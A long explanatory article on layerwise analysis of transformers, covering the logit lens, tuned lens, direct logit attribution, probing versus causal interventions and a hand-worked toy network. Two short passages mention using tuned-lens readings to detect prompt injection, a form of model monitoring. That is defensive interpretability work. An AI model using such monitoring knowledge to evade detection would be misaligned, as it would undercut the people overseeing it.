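# Layerwise analysis: locating where transformer models compute useful outputs

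## What it means for a computation to be useful at a given depth

Layerwise analysis is the study of how a neural network builds its output layer by layer. Researchers apply it to transformers, the architecture behind most large language models, to find at what depth the information behind an output becomes available and which parts of the network produce it.

Researchers have different reasons for asking at what depth a computation becomes useful. Some want to understand the models. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compare this work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code, and hope it will explain known safety problems and help anticipate new ones. Others want to monitor a running model and must choose which depth to watch. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers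 with the Tuned Lens*, read a prediction at every depth and used the resulting sequence to detect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a model's input, often with near-perfect accuracy. A third reason is to save computing time, because a model whose answer is ready early could skip the remaining layers, which engineers call early exit.

### From tokens to a prediction

A transformer language model splits its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector of numbers for each one, called its embedding. At each token position, the model then passes a vector of the same length, called the hidden state, through a stack of blocks. A small version of GPT-3 has 12 blocks and the largest has 96 (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Speech and Language Processing*). Llama 3.1 405B, released by Meta in 2024, has 126 blocks and hidden states that are 16,384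 numbers long.

A block has two parts. The attention part computes a weighted sum of information from the current position and earlier ones, with larger weights for positions that better match a query computed from the current position. The feed-forward part is a small two-layer network that works on each position separately. Only attention moves information between positions, so when an answer depends on two distant words, attention has to bring information about both to the same position before a feed-forward part can combine it.

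Neither part replaces the hidden state. Each adds its output to it, so that for block ℓ

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + F_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)),

where h_0 is the embedding and F_ℓ is the sum of what the block's attention and feed-forward parts write. (F_ℓ also depends, through attention, on the hidden states at earlier positions, which the notation leaves out.) "Depth ℓ" means the point just after block ℓ. Chaining the equation over all L blocks gives h_L = h_0 + F_1 + … + F_L. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own and every block reads from it and writes to it. What one block adds stays in the sum unless a later block actively deletes it. The contribution of a single block is simply the difference between successive hidden states, which is how *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) measures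 it.

Most current models are pre-norm: each part of a block works on a normalised copy of the stream and leaves the stream itself unnormalised. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset. Newer models usually substitute RMSNorm, which omits the subtraction. Because the stream can grow as blocks add to it, a pre-norm model needs one more normalisation, N, after the last block. The prediction for the next token is then

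p = softmax(W_U N(h_L)),

the form in which *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) also writes it. W_U is the unembedding, a matrix that turns the hidden state into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax exponentiates the scores and divides by their total, which makes them probabilities. In an example from *Large Language Models*, a chapter of the same textbook as Jurafsky and Martin's account, the text "So long and thanks for" yields logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that". If these four were the whole vocabulary, their probabilities would be 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

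Cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the actual next token, averaged over a text. If the next word above is "all", the loss is about 0.81. Perplexity is the exponential of that average, here about 2.3, which can be read as the number of equally likely tokens that would leave the model just as uncertain. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D(p‖q) = Σ p ln(p/q), measures how far a distribution q departs from a distribution p, and is zero only when the two are equal.

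Layerwise studies often use KL divergence to compare a prediction read at an intermediate depth with the model's final one, but KL divergence is not a distance, and treating it as one has misled people. The blog post *interpreting GPT* (2020), by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, introduced the logit lens, which reads an intermediate hidden state with the model's own output step. The post described predictions as jumping away from the input after the first block and then converging smoothly on the output. A reader objected that KL divergence is asymmetric and does not measure positions along a path. The jump was still there but far smaller when measured from the input's side, and nostalgebraist added a note calling the original picture misleading.

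### Three claims in one sentence

The statement that a model "computes the answer at depth ℓ" can mean at least three things.

- The extraction claim: some reader, meaning any function of the hidden state at depth ℓ, recovers the answer from it.
- The use claim: the blocks after ℓ take the answer from the hidden state at that depth, so that changing it there changes the output accordingly.
- The sufficiency claim: blocks 1 to ℓ do all the necessary work, and a specified output step gives the right answer with the remaining blocks skipped.

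Extraction is the easiest to establish, but it shows very little unless the reader is limited. The input tokens already determine the model's output, so a reader as powerful as the whole model could extract the answer from the embeddings of all positions together. Researchers therefore restrict the reader, often to a linear function, and the result then depends on the restriction as well as on the model. Sufficiency is similarly underspecified until one chooses the output step that follows block ℓ, which may be the model's own unembedding or a newly trained replacement.

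Whether later blocks use the information in a hidden state is a causal question, and decoding the state is not enough to answer it. In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) give an example in which a model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". They take a hidden state from a second prompt, at the word "Tower" after block 20, and put it into the Colosseum prompt at the same depth. The completion changes to "Paris". The logit lens, applied to the transplanted state, ranks "France" first and "Paris" only third, so the top-ranked word is a poor guide to what the later blocks do with the state.

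### A network that multiplies two bits

A toy network small enough to check by hand shows how far the answers can differ. Its input is two bits, a and b, each +1 or −1, followed by a third token that marks where the network should output the product a·b, which is +1 when the bits agree and −1 when they differ. Hidden states have four dimensions. The first token's embedding stores a in dimension 3, the second's stores b in dimension 4, and the marker's is all zeros. The network has no normalisation, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

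In block 1, the attention part at the last position gives equal weight to the two earlier tokens and doubles the resulting average, which adds a to dimension 3 and b to dimension 4. The feed-forward part of block 2 does the multiplication. Such a part uses the function ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, and it writes

ReLU(a + b) + ReLU(−a − b) − 1

into dimension 2. If the bits agree, one of the two ReLU terms is 2 and the other 0, so the result is 1. If they differ, both terms are 0 and the result is −1. Block 3 copies dimension 2 into dimension 1. The unembedding looks only at dimension 1: calling its value x, it gives the token "+1" a score of 2x and the token "−1" a score of −2x. With all three blocks in place the network puts 98.2% of its probability on the correct token, a cross-entropy of 0.018.

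Suppose three researchers examine the last position, each with a different reader. The first trains a nonlinear output head, a new network that maps the hidden state to the two answers. The second trains a linear head, and the third uses the logit lens.

| Depth | Hidden state at the last position | Nonlinear head | Linear head | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0, 0, 0) | fails | fails | fails |
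| 1 | (0, 0, a, b) | succeeds | fails | fails |
| 2 | (0, a·b, a, b) | succeeds | succeeds | fails |
| 3 | (a·b, a·b, a, b) | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |

The nonlinear head succeeds after block 1 because it can multiply the bits itself, using the same formula as block 2. No linear head can succeed there, because it would need weights v and w and a constant c such that va + wb + c is positive when the bits agree and negative when they differ. Adding the conditions for (+1, +1) and (−1, −1) gives 2c > 0, but adding those for (+1, −1) and (−1, +1) gives 2c < 0. A linear head can get at most three of the four cases right. If it is trained on all four equally with cross-entropy, the lowest loss comes from setting its weights to zero and giving each answer a probability of one half.

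After block 2, the product has its own dimension and the linear head can read it. The logit lens still reads a zero in dimension 1 and returns even odds, a perplexity of 2. It fails because the product is in a dimension it doesn't read. nostalgebraist raised the general problem in *interpreting GPT*. A model could rotate its vectors at every block and still carry out exactly the same computation, but the lens would produce nonsense.

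A fourth researcher ablates blocks, which means setting one F_ℓ to zero and running the others. Without block 3, dimension 1 stays at zero and the network gives both answers equal probability. The same happens without block 2, because block 3 then copies a zero. Without block 1, block 2 receives zeros in place of the bits, computes 0 + 0 − 1, and writes −1 whatever the input was. The network then answers "−1" every time with 98.2% confidence and is right half the time. Its average cross-entropy rises to about 2.02, much worse than the 0.69 of an even guess.

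A nonlinear head can read the answer after block 1, a linear head needs two blocks, and the original unembedding (the logit lens) needs all three. Ablation shows that the complete network depends on every block. These results are consistent because each method tests something different. The nonlinear head shows that both bits have reached the last position, the linear head shows that some block has multiplied them, and the logit lens shows that the product is encoded where the model's unembedding reads it.

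Testing the use claim requires another experiment. Flipping the sign of dimension 2 at depth 2 flips the output, because block 3 reads that dimension. Flipping dimension 3 at the same depth does not change the output, because no remaining block reads the bit a, even though it can still be read from the residual stream. At depth 3, the copy of the product in dimension 2 is also present but unused.

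### The same gaps in trained networks

Trained networks contain such leftovers too, and researchers find them most easily when the task has a known formula. In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) trained ten-block transformers to report the digit at position D of a number N written in base B. The answer is ⌊N/B^D⌋ mod B, which suggests that the model might compute B^D, then the quotient, then the remainder. The models answered 99.83% of held-out cases correctly. Linear probes, which are small linear models fitted to fixed hidden states, recovered B^D almost perfectly at the D token and explained 96% of the variance in the quotient.

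Darade and Thorat then replaced the signal that the output positions receive from the D token with the corresponding signal from another input. When the two inputs differed only in N or only in B, the answer never changed. When they differed only in D, it switched to the other input's answer 99.84% of the time. The quotient depends on all three numbers, so this signal cannot be the quotient. A separate search found a set of about a fifth of the candidate attention connections that kept 93.4% accuracy and carried N, B and D mostly separately until they met at the output. Another weakness of the probes was that they sometimes recovered the intermediate quantities nearly as well from untrained networks.

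Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, found a similar split in two-block models that predict closing brackets. Probes could decode how deeply the brackets were nested, but removing the directions the probes relied on had almost no effect on the models' accuracy. Blocking the attention link from a closing bracket to its matching opener cut accuracy on distant pairs by 0.967, while blocking a random link cut it by 0.014. The models do appear to use the nesting information, however, because further interventions indicated that it helps direct the link to the matching opener.

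In large models, the depth where information is easiest to read can be far from the depth where changing it affects the output. In *Encoded Early, Used Late*, Okamoto and Sarti (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B hold research-planning conversations between characters ranging from high-school student to professor, none of whom stated their credentials. A probe identified the partner's level of expertise best at block 8 of 80, with 79% accuracy against 25% for guessing, and fell to near chance by block 40. They then took the difference between the hidden states of two conversations that differed in one speaker's expertise, added it at various depths and measured how much of the effect reached the last block. About 1% did when the difference was added at block 8, compared with 86% at block 36. Part of this rise is built into the measure, because a change made at the last block scores about 100% by design,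 so the 1% figure is more informative than the 86%. The evidence covers one model and 28 synthetic dialogues. If the result holds more widely, steering a model at the depth where a probe reads it best may have little effect.

A hidden state can also affect the output when a linear reader can't find the result in it. At depth 1 of the toy network, a linear reader finds no product, but the output depends entirely on the bits stored there. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) studied a 12-block vision transformer that counts objects in an image. In the middle blocks, probes recovered the total count only weakly from the positions that show objects, yet moving one of those hidden states from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the model's answer from 1 to 2. In the final blocks, the probes passed 90% accuracy at the same positions, but moving the states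 had no effect.

*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a more extreme case in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that handles both images and text. At block 8, the direction in the hidden state with by far the strongest effect on the model's behaviour distinguished two kinds of task with only 54% accuracy, while randomly chosen directions averaged 82.5%.

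## Reading intermediate states with the model's own output layer

The logit lens needs no training, which makes it an easy first test for any model whose weights are available. To read the hidden state h_ℓ at one token position, a researcher applies the final normalisation and unembedding to it in place of h_L:

q_ℓ = softmax(W_U N(h_ℓ)).

The calculation works at any depth because all hidden states in a model have the same length. Repeating it at every depth gives a sequence of distributions over the vocabulary, and the last, q_L, is the model's actual output p.

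### A network with its later blocks switched off

Chaining the residual equation from depth ℓ onwards gives

h_L = h_ℓ + F_(ℓ+1) + … + F_L.

If every later output F is zero, h_L equals h_ℓ, and the ordinary output step produces exactly q_ℓ. Belrose and colleagues therefore define the logit lens as setting the later outputs to zero. On the toy network, reading depth 1 with the lens is the same as ablating blocks 2 and 3 together. The lens correctly shows what the truncated network would output, but it is a less certain guide to what the full network has computed by depth ℓ, because training fitted the unembedding only to the network's final states.

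The equivalence depends on the pre-norm design. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines Leela, a chess network that normalises the residual stream itself after each addition. Skipping Leela's later blocks would also skip these normalisations, so the study adapted the lens by zeroing what the later blocks add to the stream while keeping their normalisations.

After the last layer, the lens must reproduce the model's own output, so researchers can check their code by comparing the two. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, describe an error that this check catches. Common software returns the last hidden state with the final normalisation already applied, and an earlier version of their analysis applied it again. The doubly normalised state matched the real output's top token in only 16% to 88% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 96% to 100% after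 the correction.

### What the lens showed in GPT-2

The 2020 post *interpreting GPT* applied the lens to the largest version of GPT-2, which has 48 blocks, hidden states of 1,600 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A commenter later pointed out that a paper on the language model BERT had introduced essentially the same technique a few months earlier.

The post's main test text was the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. In the early layers, the top-ranked token was sometimes nonsense, such as "Garland", and sometimes a shallow guess of roughly the right kind. After "GPT-3, an", the lens returned "enormous" and "massive". After "an aut", it returned "oreceptor" and only later the correct ending, "oregressive". After "model with 175", it returned "million" and then settled on a comma, although the text continues with "billion". The readings converged on the model's output even when that output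 was wrong. By the middle blocks, the model's final choice was usually already near the top of the ranking.

nostalgebraist had expected early hidden states to resemble the input tokens and to turn gradually into predictions, so the jump away from the input after the first block was a surprise. A commenter found it natural: the embedding can support only a prediction based on a single word, whereas the first block brings in hundreds of words of context. The input did not vanish completely either. Later measurements in the same post showed that input tokens often kept ranks in the hundreds or thousands, which is fairly high in a vocabulary of about 50,000.

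A late reading is hard to interpret. For example, one text uses the phrase "when people say plasma" twice, and GPT-2 correctly predicts the second "plasma", but the lens ranks that word low at the predicting position until the very last blocks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, describes similar cases in which the readings stay spread over many tokens until the last few blocks.

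The information needed to copy "plasma" was in the model throughout. At the position of the first "plasma", the word stayed unusually high in the lens's ranking through the later blocks. nostalgebraist guessed that early blocks preserve rare tokens so that later positions can copy them, but noted that "G" and "PT", the pieces of the model's name, were not preserved in the same way. The late appearance of "plasma" at the predicting position shows when the word became readable there through the unembedding, but not when the model detected the repetition.

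The post gives two reasons why the lens works. Residual connections make it easy for a block to leave its input unchanged, so hidden states tend to keep the same encoding from block to block. Training also usually includes weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, which favours many small changes over one large one. If the size of a block's change were proportional to the size of its weights, one block making a change of size 1 would incur a penalty of 1, while 48 blocks making changes of size 1/48 would incur a total penalty of 48 × (1/48)² = 1/48.

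Neither reason rules out a network that rotates its vectors at every block. A residual network would have to add the difference between the old and rotated vectors each time, which is inefficient but possible. As the post acknowledges, a tendency toward small steps also doesn't explain why the input disappears so abruptly.

### Measuring agreement with the final output

Researchers usually summarise the readings with one of three numbers: the share of positions where q_ℓ and p have the same top token (top-1 agreement), the rank in q_ℓ of p's top token, or the KL divergence D(p‖q_ℓ).

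Top-1 agreement and KL divergence can give conflicting results. Suppose the model's final probabilities for two tokens are 0.51 and 0.49, and an intermediate reading gives 0.49 and 0.51. The top tokens differ, but the KL divergence is only 0.0008. If the final probabilities are instead 0.99 and 0.01 and the reading gives 0.51 and 0.49, the top tokens agree, but the divergence is 0.62. The depth at which a prediction counts as ready can therefore change by many blocks when a researcher switches measures. Rank has a similar weakness, because the second-ranked token can have a probability of 0.49 or 0.001.

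Common tokens make rank and top-1 agreement look better than they should. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) found that about a third of the final predictions of Pythia-6.9B, a 2023 model, on Wikipedia text were among the ten most frequent tokens in the language. A readout that ignored the context and always ranked tokens by frequency would therefore place the model's final prediction in its top ten at about a third of positions.

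Early readings resemble a fixed list of the most frequent tokens. Gupta and colleagues found that more than 75% of the top-ranked tokens at the first block came from the ten most frequent, and that the model replaced almost 80% of those by the end. They used the tuned lens, which corrects the readings at each depth, so a poor fit between early states and the unembedding probably doesn't fully explain this. An early reading of "the" may match the final output by chance. Comparing the lens with a fixed frequency list would show how much of the agreement depends on context.

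Ruscio and Thompson use a stricter control. They took factual questions that a model answers wrongly and looked for the correct answer in its middle blocks. They counted the answer as readable only if its best score at any of these depths beat the best scores of up to eight decoys, which were correct answers to other questions of the same type. Each decoy needs its own best depth because the highest of many readings will be high partly by chance. With eight decoys, an answer with no advantage over them would still pass about one time in nine. The correct answer passed this test for a substantial fraction of the questions, and the result held with two trained readers.

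### Models on which the lens fails

The lens works better on GPT-2 than on some other models. In 2021 nostalgebraist found that it extracted little from GPT-Neo, a family of open models similar to GPT-3. In 2023 Belrose and colleagues found that it also failed on BLOOM and OPT-125M. In both, the top-ranked token was often the input token at more than half of all depths. A reader might mistake this for evidence that the model forms its prediction only in late layers.

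nostalgebraist proposed keeping the last block and skipping only those between it and depth ℓ, so that the reading becomes

softmax(W_U N(h_ℓ + F_L(h_ℓ))).

This could help if the last block converts hidden states into the form the unembedding normally takes as input. Belrose and colleagues found that the statistics of hidden states often change sharply at the end of a network. But intermediate states are unlike the last block's inputs in training, and using the block only partly fixes the problem. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, which has 32 blocks, the readings were still uninterpretable before block 21.

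Even readings that look sensible can be biased. Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's distribution over many positions and measured its KL divergence from the model's final distribution, averaged the same way. An unbiased lens would score zero, however uncertain it was at each position. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens scored around 4 to 5 bits at most depths (2.8 to 3.5 nats, the unit used above), even with the last block kept. By the same measure, the final outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models compared (160 million and 12 billion parameters) differed by 0.0068 bits.

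The bias also affects plots of KL divergence against depth. Because KL divergence is convex, its average over positions is at least the divergence between the averages. That divergence is about 4 bits at most depths of GPT-Neo-2.7B, so the curve can't fall below about 4 bits there, whatever the hidden states contain. A curve that stays high until the last blocks may do so because the output layer is suited to reading only those blocks. Belrose and colleagues add that the readings can't be treated as a rational belief responding to evidence, because an observer can't predict which way a rational belief will move.

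Part of the problem is that the lens replaces the later blocks' outputs with zero. If the average output of those blocks is far from zero, the rest of the network can come to rely on that average as a constant, which the lens removes. A few hidden-state dimensions with very large values can also distort the readings. Learned corrections such as the tuned lens address these problems. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduced the Jacobian lens partly because the plain lens gave uninterpretable readings in early layers.

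### Splitting the final score among the blocks

The logit lens reads the running sum up to a given depth. Direct logit attribution applies the same output step to each term of the sum, and *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) accordingly presents it as an extension of the lens to single components. For a model with RMSNorm, let ρ be the root mean square of the entries of h_L, γ the normalisation's learned scale, and w the row of W_U for the token of interest. The token's final score is then

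[w·(γ⊙h_0) + w·(γ⊙F_1) + … + w·(γ⊙F_L)] / ρ,

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each term, divided by ρ, is the direct contribution of the embedding or of one block. Researchers can split a block further into its feed-forward part and its attention heads, which are parallel units that each add their own output. They often attribute the difference between two tokens' scores, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

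*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) uses this method on a model that infers labels from examples in its prompt. A group of heads in the last six blocks copies the relevant label and writes its score, while the last feed-forward parts favour whichever label has occurred most often. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) finds that when a model is told not to use a particular word, the feed-forward parts raise that word's score at every late block, even when the model avoids the word.

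The terms add up exactly, but only because the method holds ρ at its value from the complete run. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) calls this a fixed-scale approximation, since ρ actually depends on what every block writes. A two-dimensional example with two blocks shows the consequence. The learned scale is 1, and the score is the first entry of the normalised state.

| Component | Writes | Stream afterwards | Root mean square | Lens score | Direct contribution |
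|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (3.5, 3.5) | (3.5, 3.5) | 3.5 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Block 1 | (0, −3) | (3.5, 0.5) | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Block 2 | (3.5, 0.5) | (7, 1) | 5 | 1.4 | 0.7 |

Block 1 raises the lens score from 1.0 to 1.4 by shrinking the other dimension, but it receives no credit because it writes nothing to the dimension the output step reads. Block 2 only doubles the vector, and the normalisation cancels the doubling. Block 2 still receives half the credit, although deleting it would leave the score at 1.4.

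*READ* (2026), which explains the outputs of video classifiers, identifies the same error. In the model it studies, 32% to 44% of the readout direction responds only to the stream's length and so cannot change the score. The paper proposes tracking the score as each block's output is gradually added to the stream. For whole blocks, this means subtracting each lens score from the next, which gives 1.0, 0.4 and 0 in the example.

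The changing scale also matters in language models. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) removed attention heads one at a time and looked at the tokens on which each head had the largest direct effect. The resulting change in the normalisation scale offset around 30% of that effect on average. Some newer models break the additivity by applying a nonlinear function that limits the size of their final scores. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*, left two Gemma-4 models out of a comparison of score decompositions for this reason.

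Attribution also misses indirect effects. In the toy network that multiplies two bits, it gives block 3 all the credit because only block 3 writes to the dimension that the unembedding reads. But the answer also depends on blocks 1 and 2.

Direct logit attribution can also credit a component for output that later blocks erase. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) found that six heads in the third block of a four-block model removed almost all of the output of a head in the first block. On a prompt ending "either on the top or on the", attribution credited the first-block head with favouring "bottom" over "top". The head's attributed contribution stayed the same when it was fed unrelated text, so its apparent support for "bottom" did not depend on the prompt. Janiak and colleagues recommend varying the prompts and also testing the component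 with interventions.

### The lens on models of 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the plain lens widely. *LogitLens4LLMs* (Wang, 2025) introduced software for applying it to Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1, because existing tools supported only older models.

The largest models to which researchers have applied the lens include DeepSeek V3 (671 billion parameters) and Kimi K2 (a trillion). In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) asked both models questions such as the sum of the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, with a row of meaningless dots before the answer. The dots improved accuracy, which suggested that the models compute while processing them. When DeepSeek V3 answered correctly, the lens showed the first number near the start of the dots, the second further along, and the sum in the last blocks just before the answer. When it answered wrongly, the lens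 still showed both numbers but not the sum.

To recover such values without knowing them in advance, Brauer and colleagues subtracted the average reading across examples, which removes tokens that score highly regardless of the question. They then gave the 50 highest-scoring tokens to another language model, which identified the intermediate value in 82% to 94% of cases. Without that model, the value was among the top two tokens in 35% to 85% of cases. On DeepSeek V3, the plain lens found the values at the same depths and positions as the more complex Jacobian lens, with accuracy within two percentage points. However, these tasks suit the plain lens well because their intermediate results are mostly numbers or names that the vocabulary can express directly.

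Other studies use the lens only in layers where it seems reliable. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), on how multilingual models choose between writing systems, uses only the last ten layers and treats the readings as evidence of what can be decoded, without drawing causal conclusions. Comparisons between models need similar caution. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that the correct token's lead peaked at layer 24 in LLaVA-1.5, 14 in PaliGemma and 27 in Qwen2-VL. The models may compute their answers at different stages, but they also differ in size, and the lens may fit some better than others.

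Several groups use the lens to investigate errors. Qwen3 models miscount objects in a text even though probes can recover the right count from their hidden states almost perfectly. *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (2026) applies the lens at the words for the counted objects and at the last position of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, to test whether the output layer can decode the count. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) looks for the point where a wrong answer to a letter-counting question overtakes the right one. It applies the lens between the attention and feed-forward parts as well as between blocks, which helps show which part is responsible.

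The unembedding can also roughly label a direction found by other means. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) identified a direction associated with noticing mistakes in Qwen3-4B and a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. The highest-scoring tokens for this direction included "Nope", "Wait" and Chinese words for "but actually". Strengthening the direction made the models detect more errors, which is better evidence for the label than the word list alone.

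A token is a coarse label, though, because the unembedding has one row per token, whatever the word means in context. For a prompt about a programmer who filed a report after a crash, the lens on Qwen3.5-2B scored "bug" 20.37 above "insect". He et al. broke the rows of the unembedding into shared features and found that features related to software defects contributed most to this difference. For 20 ambiguous words, the contributions of eight features per meaning identified the intended sense with 89.9% accuracy, compared with 40.8% when the researchers chose the features using shuffled labels.

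## Learning a translation before reading

The logit lens gives poor readings when intermediate hidden states differ in form from the final states that the unembedding normally takes as input. Researchers have tried to correct this by mapping each layer's states to the output. The tuned lens learns its maps by training them to match the model's predictions, while the Jacobian lens calculates them from the model's derivatives. The two can give different readings of the same hidden state, because a map that predicts the answer well may not show the steps that lead to it.

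### From the logit lens to the tuned lens

Where the logit lens sets the later blocks' outputs to zero, Belrose and colleagues first substituted a learned constant, b_ℓ, which can stand in for the average of what those blocks add:

softmax(W_U N(h_ℓ + b_ℓ)).

Adding a constant shifts every hidden state by the same amount, so it can't help when the same information lies along different directions at different depths. Belrose and colleagues looked for such changes in covariance matrices, which record how much each dimension varies and which dimensions vary together. They compared the matrices from two depths by multiplying them entry by entry, adding up the products and dividing by the matrices' norms, which gives 1 if the two are proportional. In Pythia-12B, two dimensions with very large values appear at layer 4 and dominate the comparison. With those removed, similarity falls smoothly as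 the number of blocks between the two depths grows, a pattern called covariance drift.

To correct for drift, the tuned lens adds a matrix A_ℓ that maps the directions used at depth ℓ to those used at the end:

q_ℓ = softmax(W_U N(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)).

The pair (A_ℓ, b_ℓ) is the translator for depth ℓ. Drift alone doesn't prove that the encoding has changed, because blocks also alter the covariance when they add new information. A map fitted across several blocks can therefore learn some of the blocks' computation as well as a change of coordinates.

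In the toy network that multiplies two bits, the product is in dimension 2 at depth 2, where the logit lens misses it. A translator that copies dimension 2 into dimension 1 makes the lens's reading match the output exactly. At depth 1, the state holds only the separate bits, so no translator can produce the product, for the same reason that no linear head can. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026), a study of attention heads that retrieve information from the prompt, describes the same limit in full-sized models, where a head scores low even with a tuned lens if its output favours the answer only after a later feed-forward part has processed it.

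### Training the translators

Belrose and colleagues train each translator to minimise the average of D(p‖q_ℓ), where p is the model's final distribution. Since the target is the model's prediction and not the actual next token, training does not push the translator to learn facts about the text that are not reflected in the model's prediction.

The model stays frozen throughout. Each translator starts as the identity (A_ℓ = I and b_ℓ = 0), so training begins from the plain logit lens. Training runs for 250 steps of 2¹⁸ tokens, about 65.5 million tokens, using stochastic gradient descent with momentum. The learning rate starts at 1.0, or 0.25 if the lens keeps the model's last block, and falls linearly. A weight decay of 10⁻³ discourages large changes. *LatentLens* (2026), which follows this procedure for models that process images, writes the map as h + Wh + b, so weight decay pulls W toward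 zero and the translator toward the identity.

A full set of translators takes less than an hour to train on a machine with eight A40 graphics processors. Each translator is also much smaller than a new unembedding. For the largest GPT-2, A_ℓ has 1,600 × 1,600 entries, or about 2.6 million, while training a separate unembedding for each depth would need about 80 million entries per unembedding.

Din and colleagues proposed a similar method at about the same time in *Jump to Conclusions* (2023). They used least squares to fit a linear shortcut, a matrix that predicts a later hidden state from an earlier one. Least squares penalises errors in every dimension, including those the unembedding ignores, whereas the tuned lens's loss penalises only errors that change the prediction. Because its target is a hidden state, a shortcut can also predict the state at an intermediate layer, not just the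 final one. Belrose and colleagues left a comparison of the two methods to future work.

### How well the translated readings match the output

On the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every depth, and its readings varied less between separately trained models. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, it produced sensible predictions well before block 21, where the logit lens's output first became readable, and it was much less biased toward particular tokens. On BLOOM-560M, learning a translation helped whether or not the lens kept the last block, so the two corrections are complementary.

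In early layers, however, the improvement may have little to do with the hidden state. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic examined a tuned lens for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the first third of the network, the lens's matrix was effectively the identity, and removing b_ℓ made its readings almost identical to those of the logit lens. The advantage came from b_ℓ, a constant that can raise the scores of common tokens but carries no information about the text being read.

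Belrose and colleagues also tested each translator at depths where it had not been trained. They defined the transfer penalty from ℓ to ℓ′ as the increase in cross-entropy when a translator trained at ℓ is applied to states from ℓ′. In Pythia-12B the penalty was small between nearby depths and larger where the covariances were less alike (a rank correlation of −0.78 between penalty and similarity). This supports the idea that the encoding changes gradually. The pair of very large dimensions was an exception. Translators trained after these appear did badly on earlier states, while the penalty was smaller in the other direction.

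Translators trained on LLaMA-13B also worked on Vicuna-13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it. On general web text, their predictions diverged from Vicuna's output by at most 0.3 bits per byte more than those of translators trained on Vicuna itself. On a set of conversations, the difference was not significant.

Better translation can change conclusions about depth. Belrose and colleagues define a prompt's prediction depth as the number of blocks after which the top-ranked answer stops changing. They compared it with the point in training after which Pythia-12B's answer to the same prompt stopped changing, expecting difficult prompts to settle late on both measures. With the tuned lens, the correlation was positive on all 11 tasks, from 0.16 to 0.66, and higher than with the logit lens on eight. On a task about duplicate questions, the correlation was 0.59 with the tuned lens but −0.34 with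 the logit lens, which alone would have suggested that prompts learned late in training tended to settle early in the network.

Other comparisons are less favourable. In the test that used tuned-lens readings to detect prompt injections, a simpler detector that used only a middle-layer hidden state did at least as well on eight of nine tasks. *LatentLens* found that translators raised the share of interpretable readings at image positions by 1.8 percentage points in one vision-language model and lowered it in three others. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which studies whether open models can help explain closed ones, repeated a layerwise analysis with tuned lenses and found no significant change. That check used only one random seed and a sparse set of depths.

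*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) shows that a more accurate lens can be worse for choosing where to steer a model. Steering means adding a vector to a hidden state to change what the model does. On Gemma-2-2B, translation raised the lens's accuracy on geography questions at layer 22 from 0.26 to 0.70. The study then used each lens to choose the best layer for steering on five kinds of task. The plain lens identified the best layer or one nearly as good on four, but the tuned lens did so only on geography. On analogies, the tuned lens pointed to layer 21 instead of 24, the best layer, and steering at 21 had only 8% of the best effect. The study's explanation is that the plain lens measures exactly what the study's steering method acts on.

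### Causal basis extraction

A translator could reach a low loss by relying on features that the model doesn't use. Belrose and colleagues tested for this with causal basis extraction, which searches for the directions the lens depends on most.

The search starts by erasing a direction v, which means setting the hidden state's component along v to its average over the dataset. The influence of v on the lens is the average KL divergence between the lens's outputs before and after erasure:

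σ(v) = E[D(q_ℓ(h) ‖ q_ℓ(h with v erased))].

An optimiser finds the unit vector with the greatest influence, then searches for the most influential vector at right angles to the first, and repeats the process to build a list. The optimiser can miss the true maximum, so the researchers sort the list by influence at the end.

They then erased each direction from the model's hidden states at the same depth, ran the remaining blocks, and measured the change in the output. At layer 18 of Pythia-410M, a direction's influence on the lens had a rank correlation of 0.89 with its influence on the model. No direction had a large influence on the lens but little on the model. The model was also sensitive to directions that hardly affected the lens, and erasing even the least influential direction changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits.

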